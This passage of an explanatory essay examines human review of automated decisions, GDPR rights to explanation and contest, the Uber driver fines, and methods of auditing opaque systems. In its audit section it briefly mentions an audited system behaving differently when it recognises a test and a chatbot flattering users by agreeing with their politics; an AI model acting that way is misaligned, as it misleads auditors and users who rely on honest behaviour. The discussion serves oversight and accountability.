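That interpretation seems doubtful, because cadets counted as "rejecting" advice whenever they didn't switch answers. Cadets made 2,360 identifications, of which 44% came with AI advice, and half of those were in the easier rounds. This gives about 520, almost exactly the 516 rounds in the analysis. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, heard the AI confirm it and kept her answer would count as having rejected good advice. This problem seems larger than the one Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, which is that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

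The difference in following bad advice is more convincing, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and performance in practice rounds. They suggest that military training may explain it, but they can't show this because the groups differed in many ways and the public survey took place three years earlier.

People sometimes ignore a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

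These studies suggest that a reviewer's ability to catch mistakes depends heavily on having their own evidence about the case. A hotline worker knows what the caller has said, and an admissions officer has read the essay. Each can form an opinion without the score, so a wrong score may look odd to them. The Washington participants had résumés, but the researchers had deliberately made the résumés equally good, so the AI's advice was the main difference between the candidates. Ruth's official had no evidence apart from the score.

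### Can better design make people better reviewers?

Beck and colleagues found that even a little extra work affects what reviewers report. When participants marked the AI's figure as wrong, half had to enter the right figure and half only had to click. Those who had to enter a figure made fewer corrections. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was about the same. A benefits office that wants officials to override bad scores should therefore be careful about requiring a written justification for every override but not for accepting a score.

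The choice of reviewer also matters. Participants who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall than those who liked it, although they also rejected more correct figures. The AI was wrong in four of the seven tables that counted towards the results. On a task where it was rarely wrong, the sceptics' false alarms might outweigh the errors they caught, so the result doesn't show that an office should hire only sceptics.

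Some evidence suggests that people respond sensibly to information about a tool's reliability. The West Point cadets switched answers 8.5% of the time when told that their adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% of the time when told that testing was still in progress. The comparison group made almost no distinction between the two.

The evidence for making people aware of their own biases is weaker. Some of the Washington participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. This test measures how quickly someone pairs racial groups with ideas such as high or low status. Those who took it first chose candidates who went against the stereotype up to 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

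A more ambitious idea is to show reviewers how biased a tool is as they use it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 members of the public decided whether to grant parole to people in invented case files. They made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how far the AI supposedly favoured one ethnic group.

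The main result was that people treated groups more equally when they had the chart. Without help, a typical participant's accuracy differed by 26.6 percentage points between Black and white candidates. The gap was 16.7 points with the AI's recommendation and 11.1 with both the recommendation and the chart. The gap between men and women shrank similarly.

This comparison has a serious problem, though, because participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and a gap based on fewer decisions will usually be larger by chance. Suppose a person with no bias gets each decision right 60% of the time, roughly the participants' accuracy throughout. With four Black and four white candidates, luck alone would produce an average gap of about 27 points. The gap would be about 19 points with eight of each and 14 with 16 of each. Chance could therefore account for most of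 the reported improvement. Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation beforehand and found that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures.

The chart didn't improve overall accuracy or significantly reduce how often people agreed with the AI, and participants found the system harder to use. When people refused parole, they were right 63% of the time with the chart and 45% when working alone, but the 45% is based on very few refusals per person. The idea may still be good. A fair test would give everyone the same number of decisions in each condition, and preferably use people who make such decisions for a living.

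### Who takes the blame

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that if reviewers often miss errors, requiring review could do more harm than having no such rule. The paper examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world, nearly half of which restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Green argues that such policies rely on people to oversee algorithms, which most research suggests they can't do reliably.

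On this view, the greater danger is that the promise of review leads people to accept a bad system. A city would face objections if it proposed letting an error-prone tool refuse benefits by itself. Those objections may fade if an official approves each refusal, even though the tool is just as bad. The public feels safer, and the agency avoids the question of whether it should use the tool at all. Green would require agencies to show that both the tool and the review work before adopting them.

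Green's first point now looks too sweeping, because the hotline workers did catch wrong scores. Rules can also exclude token reviewers. Under the EU's data protection law, a nominal review or routine approval is unlikely to be enough, according to the National Law Review. But Green's second point holds even if some reviewers catch mistakes, because most agencies can claim the benefit of having a reviewer without checking whether she catches any.

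Human review can also shift blame from the organisation to its most junior staff. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

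One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, for which the operators took much of the blame. A valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators made mistakes partly because the designers had given them the wrong information.

Ruth's official is in much the same position. If a newspaper took up the case, the city could truthfully say that a trained person had made the decision. The official could reply that she had ten minutes to decide and a number to go on. Both the city and the software company would have an interest in treating the refusal as the official's mistake. If they did, the next official would get the same screen.

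### What a reviewer needs

The evidence that more time helps reviewers is weaker than one might expect. In the emissions experiment, there was almost no simple correlation between time spent and accuracy. An analysis that adjusted for age, attitudes and other differences found that slower participants caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. Extra time probably helps only when the reviewer has information to examine, so an hour would not have helped Ruth's official, who had only the number 87.

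Information therefore seems to matter more. The reviewer needs the facts the software used and, ideally, some it didn't, such as the original form or a conversation with the applicant. She also needs to know what the score means and how often it is wrong. Sele and Chugunova similarly say that the value of human review depends on the tool's reliability, the reviewer's expertise, and whether she can see and understand the algorithm's inputs.

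A reviewer also needs the authority to act on what she finds. Australia's aged-care assessors had met their clients and often thought the result was wrong, but couldn't change it. Formal authority may not be enough if every override requires a supervisor's signature or lowers the official's output for the day. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, which suggests that some people who can override it don't know when their employer wants them to.

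Finally, reviewers need feedback. An official who never hears that a tribunal reversed her decision cannot learn from it that she trusts the score too much. EU Policy Lab recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. None of these experiments tested whether such feedback works over months of real cases, but an office could test it fairly cheaply by planting known errors in some of the files, as Rahman proposed for monitors in general, and telling officials afterwards which ones they had missed. The results would also let the city estimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

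## Can the person affected get an explanation and contest the decision?

Ruth Dacey knows what she earns, but the two officials who refused her claim did not. People affected by an automated decision often have evidence that a reviewer lacks, so telling them the reasons and letting them object could catch mistakes that nobody inside the organisation would notice. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people in the EU some legal rights to an explanation and to contest the decision.

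### What the GDPR promises

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is the standard example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

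Article 15 lets anyone ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The organisation normally has a month to reply and usually can't charge. If it makes automated decisions that Article 22 covers, Article 15(1)(h) also requires it to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to explain the significance and likely consequences of those decisions for the person.

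The plain copy of her data would probably be the most useful to Ruth. It would show the wrong declared income, 260 euros, and Article 16 would let her have it corrected. She wouldn't need to prove that software had made the decision, or understand any of its 500 decision trees. But she would have to think of asking for the copy, and the refusal letter gave her no reason to suspect an error in her data.

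A copy of the data helps less when the data are accurate and the person objects to how the software used them. That person needs an explanation, but Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR don't contain the word. It appears in Recital 71, and recitals are introductory text that courts use to interpret the law but that isn't itself binding.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of a particular decision (*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*). On their reading, people are entitled to learn only how a system works in general. A lender could tell applicants that it considers income and missed payments without telling those it refused why.

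They argued partly from the law's drafting history. The European Parliament had wanted a right to explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it only in the recital, which suggests that the omission was deliberate. They also compared Article 15 with Articles 13 and 14, which list what an organisation must tell people around the time it obtains their data. All three articles use the phrase "the logic involved". When an organisation first obtains someone's data, there is usually no decision to explain yet, so the phrase must refer there to the system in general, and it would be odd for it to mean something else in Article 15.

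Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*. They pointed out that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, and that Article 22 gives that person a right to contest the decision, which is hard to do without knowing the reason for it. A person can also use Article 15 after a decision, when there is something specific to explain. They doubted that anyone could neatly separate a general explanation from a specific one, because someone who knows exactly how a system works and what data it used can work out why it produced a given result.

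That last argument works for a points card but not so well for 500 decision trees. Wachter and colleagues seem to have been right about the drafting history, but Selbst and Powles better explained what the rights are for. The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, has since moved a long way towards Selbst and Powles's position.

### What the Court of Justice decided

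The first of two important cases concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only a broad outline. It claimed that the weighting was a trade secret, and that it only sent information to lenders and made no decisions itself.

In December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the Court had found that only the lender made the decision, the applicant could not have got an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would not have owed one, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court also interpreted Article 22 as a ban that organisations must obey whether or not anyone objects.

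The Court didn't say how strongly a decision must rely on a score for the rule to apply. Reliance was clear in the case it considered, because the German court that referred it had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every instance. Ruth's case is less certain because the city both calculated the score and made the decision, whereas the judgment was about a score that one organisation passes to another. Still, her official had no other basis for deciding, so a court could reasonably find that the score had decided the claim.

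The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer a poor credit risk. In February 2025 (case C-203/22), the Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to that person's data. A complicated formula is not enough, but the Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell people the extent to which different data would have led to a different result.

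Dun & Bradstreet had also invoked trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal them, but the Court held that a country can't impose such a blanket rule. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much to disclose. Eric Loomis had no comparable procedure in Wisconsin.

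These judgments have begun to influence authorities. A German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations in November 2025, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published 31 pages of draft guidance on explaining automated decisions, including how trade secrets can limit an explanation. But it remains unclear how anyone can explain a large neural network briefly, intelligibly and accurately, and the person who receives the explanation will rarely be able to tell whether it is accurate.

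### New rights, and attempts to narrow the old ones

A decision can fall outside Article 22 if a person signs off on it, unless a court accepts that the score had already settled the outcome. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final choice. Someone who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If her city's tool counts as high-risk, Ruth could use this right to learn about the score. But Article 86 doesn't give her a right to contest the decision, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right to an explanation.

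People also need to know that a system was involved before they can ask about it, and Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell them. Under the agreement that EU lawmakers reached in May 2026, this duty applies to the listed high-risk uses from December 2027 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*). Article 86 isn't in the chapter that lawmakers postponed, but it relies on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system, so people probably can't make much use of it before then.

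The European Commission wants to loosen the GDPR. In November 2025 it proposed turning Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, seemed to drop the rewrite in an early draft of its position, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) explains that by May the Council had taken up most of the rewrite, but had restored the words "right not to be subject" and moved the clarification about contracts to a non-binding recital. Barczentewicz, who favours looser rules, regrets that move.

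The Commission's proposal would also limit the right of access, allowing people to use it only for data protection purposes, according to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels. That could be a problem for Ruth, who wants to win a benefits appeal, although she could fairly reply that she is checking whether her data are accurate. The Council's version is milder. According to the *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, it would let organisations treat a request as excessive if they can show "an abusive intention", such as sending many near-identical requests purely to cause harm.

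None of this is law yet. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but that talks can't start until the European Parliament agrees its own.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed Britain's version of Article 22 so that organisations can generally let software make significant decisions alone, without relying on one of the three exceptions. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations that automate these decisions must tell people about the decision, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest it. The right to contest now matters more because it has to provide some of the protection that the ban used to provide.

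### Two true explanations of one refusal

In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice hinted at a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different about a person's case for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They argued that organisations could offer them whatever the law required, and that people could use them to understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

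Suppose a lender gives each applicant this score and requires at least 60:

score = 2 × income in thousands of euros − 5 × number of missed payments.

An applicant with an income of 30,000 euros and two missed payments scores 2 × 30 − 5 × 2 = 50, so the lender refuses her. With an income of 35,000 euros, she would have scored 70 − 10 = 60 and passed. With no missed payments, she would have scored 60 − 0 = 60 and also passed. Both explanations are true, and so is a mixture of the two, since an income of 32,500 euros and one missed payment would give 65 − 5 = 60.

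If the lender mentions her income, she might look for a better-paid job or ask to borrow jointly with someone else. If it mentions the missed payments, she might wait until they drop off her record, since she can't go back and pay on time. Someone who needs the money this year would therefore find the explanation about income more useful, provided she has any chance of earning another 5,000 euros.

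Software usually chooses between counterfactuals by looking for the smallest change. But 5,000 euros of income and two missed payments are in different units, so somebody has to decide how to compare them. One method divides each change by how much that figure typically varies among applicants, which makes the advice depend on who else applied. If incomes typically vary by 10,000 euros and missed payments by one, the income change counts as 5,000 / 10,000 = 0.5 and the missed payments as 2 / 1 = 2, so the software tells the applicant about her income. If incomes vary by only 2,000 euros, the income change counts as 5,000 / 2,000 = 2.5, and the software tells her about the missed payments instead, even though the lender's rule and her own record are the same.

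Solon Barocas, Selbst and Manish Raghavan argued in 2020 that choices like this give the organisation a good deal of power over what people learn, and that the organisation often knows too little about their lives to choose well. A lender can't tell whether an applicant could work more hours or has a sick parent to look after. The advice can also go out of date. If the lender raises the pass mark to 65 while she is looking for a better job, an income of 35,000 euros will no longer be enough.

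Counterfactuals are even less useful for finding mistakes. Suppose both missed payments belong to another customer with the same name. The applicant's real score is 60, and the lender should have accepted her. If she hears only that she would have passed with an income of 35,000 euros, she may spend a year trying to earn more to get a loan she already qualified for. The explanation about missed payments might make her suspicious, but only because she knows she has never missed one. Neither explanation includes the data the lender used.

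She also cannot tell whether the rule is fair. Both explanations would still be true if missed payments barely predicted who repays, because they follow from the rule whether or not it makes sense. Ji (2026) makes a broader version of this criticism in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observing that research on helping people reverse bad decisions usually begins after someone else has decided what those people should aim for.

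Counterfactuals are still useful. A lender can calculate them for a system of 500 trees without publishing the trees, and "you would have passed with an income of 35,000 euros" is much easier to understand than a list of weights. But the lender should offer several, and print the data it used next to them. For the applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payments, the line "missed payments: 2" would be more useful than any counterfactual.

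### The Uber drivers

The largest penalty so far for automated decisions under the GDPR came from a complaint on behalf of French Uber drivers. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, filed it with the CNIL, France's data protection authority, in 2020 and added to it in 2021, eventually representing 171 drivers. The drivers objected to how Uber informed them, to its transfers of their data outside the EU, and to automated decisions that cut them off from the platform, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch data protection authority (AP) took over the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

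Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored how people drove and how customers rated them. It suspended some drivers on suspicion of fraud, such as taking detours to increase the fare or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. Low ratings could also lead to suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent removal. The AP found that no human took part in these decisions. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while suspended. The AP also concluded that Uber hadn't told them enough about the automated decisions.

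The complaint led to three fines. In December 2023 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) fined Uber 10 million euros for failing to inform drivers properly, partly because Uber had offered them guidance notes only in English (*Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber*, 2023). In July 2024 the AP fined it another 290 million euros for sending drivers' data to the United States. The third fine, announced on 21 August 2026, was 824,990,000 euros for the automated decisions themselves. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists breaches of Article 22 and of Article 13, on informing people.

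Uber disputes both the findings and the size of the fine. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never permanently removed those drivers without human review, and that it has never automated permanent removals. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports a weaker version of the last claim, that Uber no longer automates permanent removals. The stronger version contradicts the AP's finding that software alone permanently removed some drivers with low ratings.

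Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It removed 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. This objection has some merit, since the GDPR requires regulators to consider how many people a breach affected. But the figure covers only one of the years in question and excludes the drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. The AP based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about 44.5 billion euros in 2025. The fine is 1.85% of that, and the legal maximum is 4%.

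The AP accepts that Uber has stopped the practices. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Courts can reduce or annul a large fine on appeal. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines announced until then.

It is encouraging that a group of drivers, with help, got a regulator to act against a very large company, but the case looks much worse as a remedy for the drivers. Someone whom Uber blocked in 2019 waited about seven years for a finding that the decision was unlawful, while a driver who couldn't pay the rent needed someone to look at the account that week. A fine doesn't compensate anyone, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that had helped the drivers request the data behind the decisions, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

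### What a working challenge needs

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban's *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) examines what a procedure for contesting automated decisions might look like. It compares the GDPR with older laws for disputing a private company's decision, such as American rules on credit card bills and on removing copyrighted material from websites. Some of these laws prescribe each step, while others set a general standard and leave companies to work out the procedure. The GDPR takes the general approach. Article 22 doesn't specify who should hear the challenge, what evidence they must consider or what the person must show to win.

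Before people can challenge a decision, they must be notified of it and told that they can object. Many don't know they can, even where the law is clear. According to PPC Land, a survey the AP published in April 2026 found that nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of their right to human intervention. A line in the refusal letter would tell them about this right when they need it.

The notice of a decision should include the reasons for it, because people who have to request them separately may run out of time or give up. The reasons should cover the data the organisation used and the facts that counted most.

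Like any reviewer, the person who hears the challenge needs evidence beyond the score and the power to change the decision, and preferably shouldn't be a close colleague of whoever made it. Draft guidance that the AP issued in 2025 would require reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software, and to use it when they should.

In the United States, the Fair Credit Billing Act sets precise deadlines for credit card disputes. A customer has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and settle the dispute within two billing cycles, and within 90 days at most. Until then, it can't try to collect the disputed amount. That rule matters as much as the deadlines because it gives the company a reason to settle quickly. A platform that has blocked a driver loses little by delaying, even though the driver goes without income in the meantime.

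The EU's Platform Work Directive sets similar rules for platform workers. A human must decide any suspension or removal, and the platform must give written reasons by the day it takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so nobody knows yet how well it works. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) suggests that the Uber appeal could help settle when a person who approves the software's recommendation has really made the decision, a question the directive also raises.

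A challenge also needs a standard by which it can succeed. Kaminski and Urban distinguish laws that give people only a procedure from those that also define what they are entitled to. A credit card customer wins by showing that the charge was one of the errors the Act lists. Ruth has an entitlement too, because a law sets the income limit for help with rent. A rejected borrower is in a weaker position, because nobody has a general right to a loan. She can show that the missed payments weren't hers. But if the data are correct and she just thinks that five points is too harsh, the lender can hear her out and refuse her again.

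Finally, an organisation that reverses a decision after a successful challenge should have to record why and search its other cases for the same fault. Otherwise it can settle with the few who complain and continue as before, as the Robodebt department did after a tribunal member rejected income averaging in 2017.

### Who appeals, and who doesn't

Reliable figures on challenges to automated decisions are scarce, because most organisations don't publish them and few records separate software's decisions from people's. American health insurance gives some idea of the pattern. In 2023, insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the federal programme for older people, refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to the health-policy research group KFF. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7%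 of the ones they reconsidered.

That is about 374,000 appeals and 306,000 reversals, which leaves some 2.8 million refusals that nobody appealed. As with Australia's aged-care reviews, people who appeal probably have stronger cases, so the success rate among the rest would have been lower than 81.7%. But even at 10%, another 283,000 appeals would have succeeded, nearly as many as actually did. The low rate of appeals is therefore weak evidence of whether the refusals were right.

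Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale's *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) argues from this sort of problem that a right to explanation is probably not the remedy people need, because most of them lack the time, money and expertise to use it. An individual right makes each person responsible for policing a system that somebody else built and profits from. The organisation can then point to its appeals page as evidence that it treats people fairly.

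The burden also falls unevenly. Ji describes disadvantaged people as having fewer trusted guides, less familiarity with institutions and less room to recover from a wrong turn. Ji is writing about how AI steers people's larger life choices, but the same disadvantages apply to appeals. An office worker can write to the council during lunch, while Ruth may lose half a day's wages to attend a hearing. If poorer people receive more automated refusals and appeal fewer of them, an appeals system could even widen the gap between them and everyone else, because it would mostly correct mistakes about people who were already better off.

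This is a strong objection to relying on individual rights alone, and I doubt that clearer letters would fully answer it.

Organisations can, however, take over much of the work of contesting a decision. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit body to complain for them, which is how 171 drivers shared one case. Such bodies can afford lawyers and can notice when many clients have the same problem. They also have limited budgets, and tend to choose cases that could set a precedent over cases about a single typing error.

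Agencies could take some of the burden off applicants by checking some refusals without waiting for an appeal. If Ruth's city picked 200 refusals at random each year and phoned the applicants to confirm the figures, it would reach people who would never have complained. It would also learn roughly how often its refusals are wrong, which it can't learn from appeals.

Individual challenges would still be useful. A check of 200 files would probably miss Ruth's, and she is the only person with a strong reason to care about that error. Once she points it out, the city could search for other claims where the declared income is exactly 1,000 euros below the tax record, and write to those people before they have to appeal.

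## What can an audit find out about a system whose workings are hidden?

An appeal could correct Ruth Dacey's refusal, but it wouldn't show whether the city's software refuses too many women or too many people born abroad. That would require examining many decisions together. An algorithm audit is a systematic test of a decision system, or of the organisation using it, against a stated standard. What it can find depends largely on what the auditor has access to. She may have only a list of past results, or she may be able to run her own cases, inspect the data and code, study the internal calculations, or read the organisation's files and question its staff.

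### Counting who passed

The simplest audit needs only past decisions and the group each person belongs to. Suppose an employer's software screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and passes 300 men and 210 women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so for women it is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70.

American regulators have compared such ratios with a benchmark of 0.80, known as the four-fifths rule, since federal agencies adopted common guidelines on employee selection in 1978. The benchmark may soon lose its official backing. In October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, submitted for review a final rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its guidelines, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*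 (2026). Employers could still face claims over practices that disproportionately exclude one group, because the Civil Rights Act itself creates that liability.

The 0.70 is an estimate, and another 2,000 applicants would have given a slightly different figure. Statisticians usually calculate the margin of error on the logarithm of the ratio, which here has a standard error of

√(1/210 − 1/1,000 + 1/300 − 1/1,000) ≈ 0.078.

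The logarithm of 0.70 is −0.357. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval from −0.510 to −0.204, which converts back to ratios from about 0.60 to 0.82. The interval excludes 1, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap between men and women. But it includes the benchmark of 0.80, so even with this many applicants the auditor can't be confident that the true ratio is below it.

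Whether the employer fails depends on what the auditor presumes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor keeps a presumption unless the evidence against it is strong enough. If she presumes that the employer complies, she must decide how much risk to accept of failing an employer that does comply. At a risk of 2.5%, this employer passes because the upper limit is 0.82. At 5%, the upper limit drops to just under 0.80, and the employer fails.

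If she presumes that the employer does not comply, it has to prove that its ratio is at least 0.80. This could be hard even for a fairly even-handed employer. If 270 women had passed instead of 210, the ratio would be 0.90, but the interval would run from 0.78 to 1.03, which still includes values below 0.80.

The presumption also affects how much data an employer wants to share. Suppose it gives the auditor records for only 100 men and 100 women, with the same selection rates as before. The ratio is still 0.70, but the interval now runs from 0.43 to 1.14, which is compatible with the software favouring women. Cen and Alur point out that if the auditor presumes compliance, the employer therefore has no reason to release more data than it must. They also note that a statistically significant result can reject a presumption but never confirm it. A rule that simply demands a "statistically significant"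 audit, as New York City's does for hiring tools, is therefore ambiguous.

Even a very precise ratio would leave out a lot. Suppose the job requires a forklift licence, which 600 of the men and 420 of the women hold, and the software passes half of each licensed group. Then 300 men and 210 women pass, although licensed men and women pass at the same rate. The auditor should then ask whether the job really needs a licence. The software can also be biased when the ratio is good. If the women who applied were better qualified than the men, a ratio of 1.00 might mean that the software had marked the women down.

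The ratio leaves out people who never applied, perhaps because the employer advertised the job mostly where men would see it. It also doesn't show what caused a gap, since the software, the employer's cut-off score and a recruiter who overrides the software could each produce the same one.

The choice of cut-off can reverse an audit's result. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas on a scale of one to five. When only a five counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants. When a four or five counted, white applicants passed more often, and when a three or higher counted, the groups passed at nearly equal rates. Some of these differences were too imprecise to be sure of, but an employer could have chosen whichever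 cut-off gave the most favourable ratio of pass rates.

### Running cases of one's own

An auditor who can submit her own cases and see the results has "black-box access". Gaebler and colleagues used it to separate bias from real differences between applicants. They made eight versions of each application, changing the name, pronouns and similar clues so that the applicant appeared to be a man or a woman from one of four racial groups. The qualifications stayed the same, so any consistent difference in the ratings had to come from those clues. The eight language models they tested, all now old, generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. Other studies have found the opposite, so an auditor can't assume that a result for one job or model applies to another.

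Swapping names can also miss bias. A model that doesn't use names would pass the test even if it marked down career histories common among women. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the impact ratios hardly changed. A statistical model could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately from what remained.

In Ruth's city, an auditor could vary only the applicant's nationality and see whether the score changed, without reading any of the 500 decision trees.

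Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit, because it tests the system people actually face. They compare it to crash-testing a car. The company doesn't have to reveal its code, and the same test can work on systems with very different designs. They also write that the results are certain to match how the system behaves in practice. That seems too strong, because an audited party may behave differently when it recognises a test.

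The main objection is that tests can reveal a fault but can't prove that there isn't one. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) develops this objection at length. If a fault affects one typical claim in 1,000, an auditor who tests 3,000 typical claims has a 95% chance of finding it (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). But if the fault arises only when somebody has two employers and has recently changed their name, those 3,000 claims may not include an example.

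Even when the auditor finds a fault, she may not learn why it happened. If the score rises when she changes the nationality, the city may have programmed the software to treat foreigners as suspicious, or the software may have derived that pattern from past cases. The city would need to know the cause before it could fix the problem.

### Data, code and internal calculations

An auditor with access to the training data might notice that it contains very few self-employed people, or that officials had investigated some neighbourhoods much more than others. Either finding would suggest what might have gone wrong, so she would know what to test. But she couldn't tell from the data alone what the finished system does. Cen and Alur point out that developers can build many models from the same data, and that these may differ in both accuracy and fairness.

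The same is true of the instructions for building the system, although they can reveal a questionable choice early. Around 2017, Facebook's method for ranking posts weighted emotional reactions, such as anger, five times as heavily as likes. Its data scientists found that posts that made people angry were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. According to Cen and Alur, the company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the instructions could at least have questioned the weighting.

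Reading code is also less reliable than it sounds. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw in software that much of the internet used. The flaw came from a common programming mistake in code that anyone could read, but nobody noticed it for two years.

An auditor who has the finished model can examine its calculations. In Ruth's city, she could search all 500 trees and find out within minutes whether any of them contains a question about citizenship. A neural network has no labelled questions to search, but Casper and colleagues explain that access to its weights still helps. The auditor can use the weights to calculate which small changes to a case would push the result furthest in the wrong direction, so she finds failures much faster than by guessing.

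The auditor can also check what information the network has picked up. Casper and colleagues discuss this check for a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics, but it would also suit a lender worried about religious bias. The auditor trains a second program to predict each applicant's religion from the network's intermediate values. If the program can't do better than chance, this is stronger evidence that religion plays no part than a batch of test cases would be. If it succeeds, the auditor has learned less, because a network can contain information without using it. These methods are still imperfect, especially for large models.

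Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses remotely without being able to copy the model, or having them work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. They think that adding confidentiality contracts could make the risk about as low as the one companies already accept from their own staff.

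Cen and Alur agree that some audits need more than black-box access, but they think full access is often unnecessary, partly because auditors can't design a special inspection for every system. This seems right for a benefits score. An auditor of Ruth's city would probably learn more from the paper forms than from the decision trees, since the trees worked as intended on the wrong number.

### An audit of Barcelona's job service

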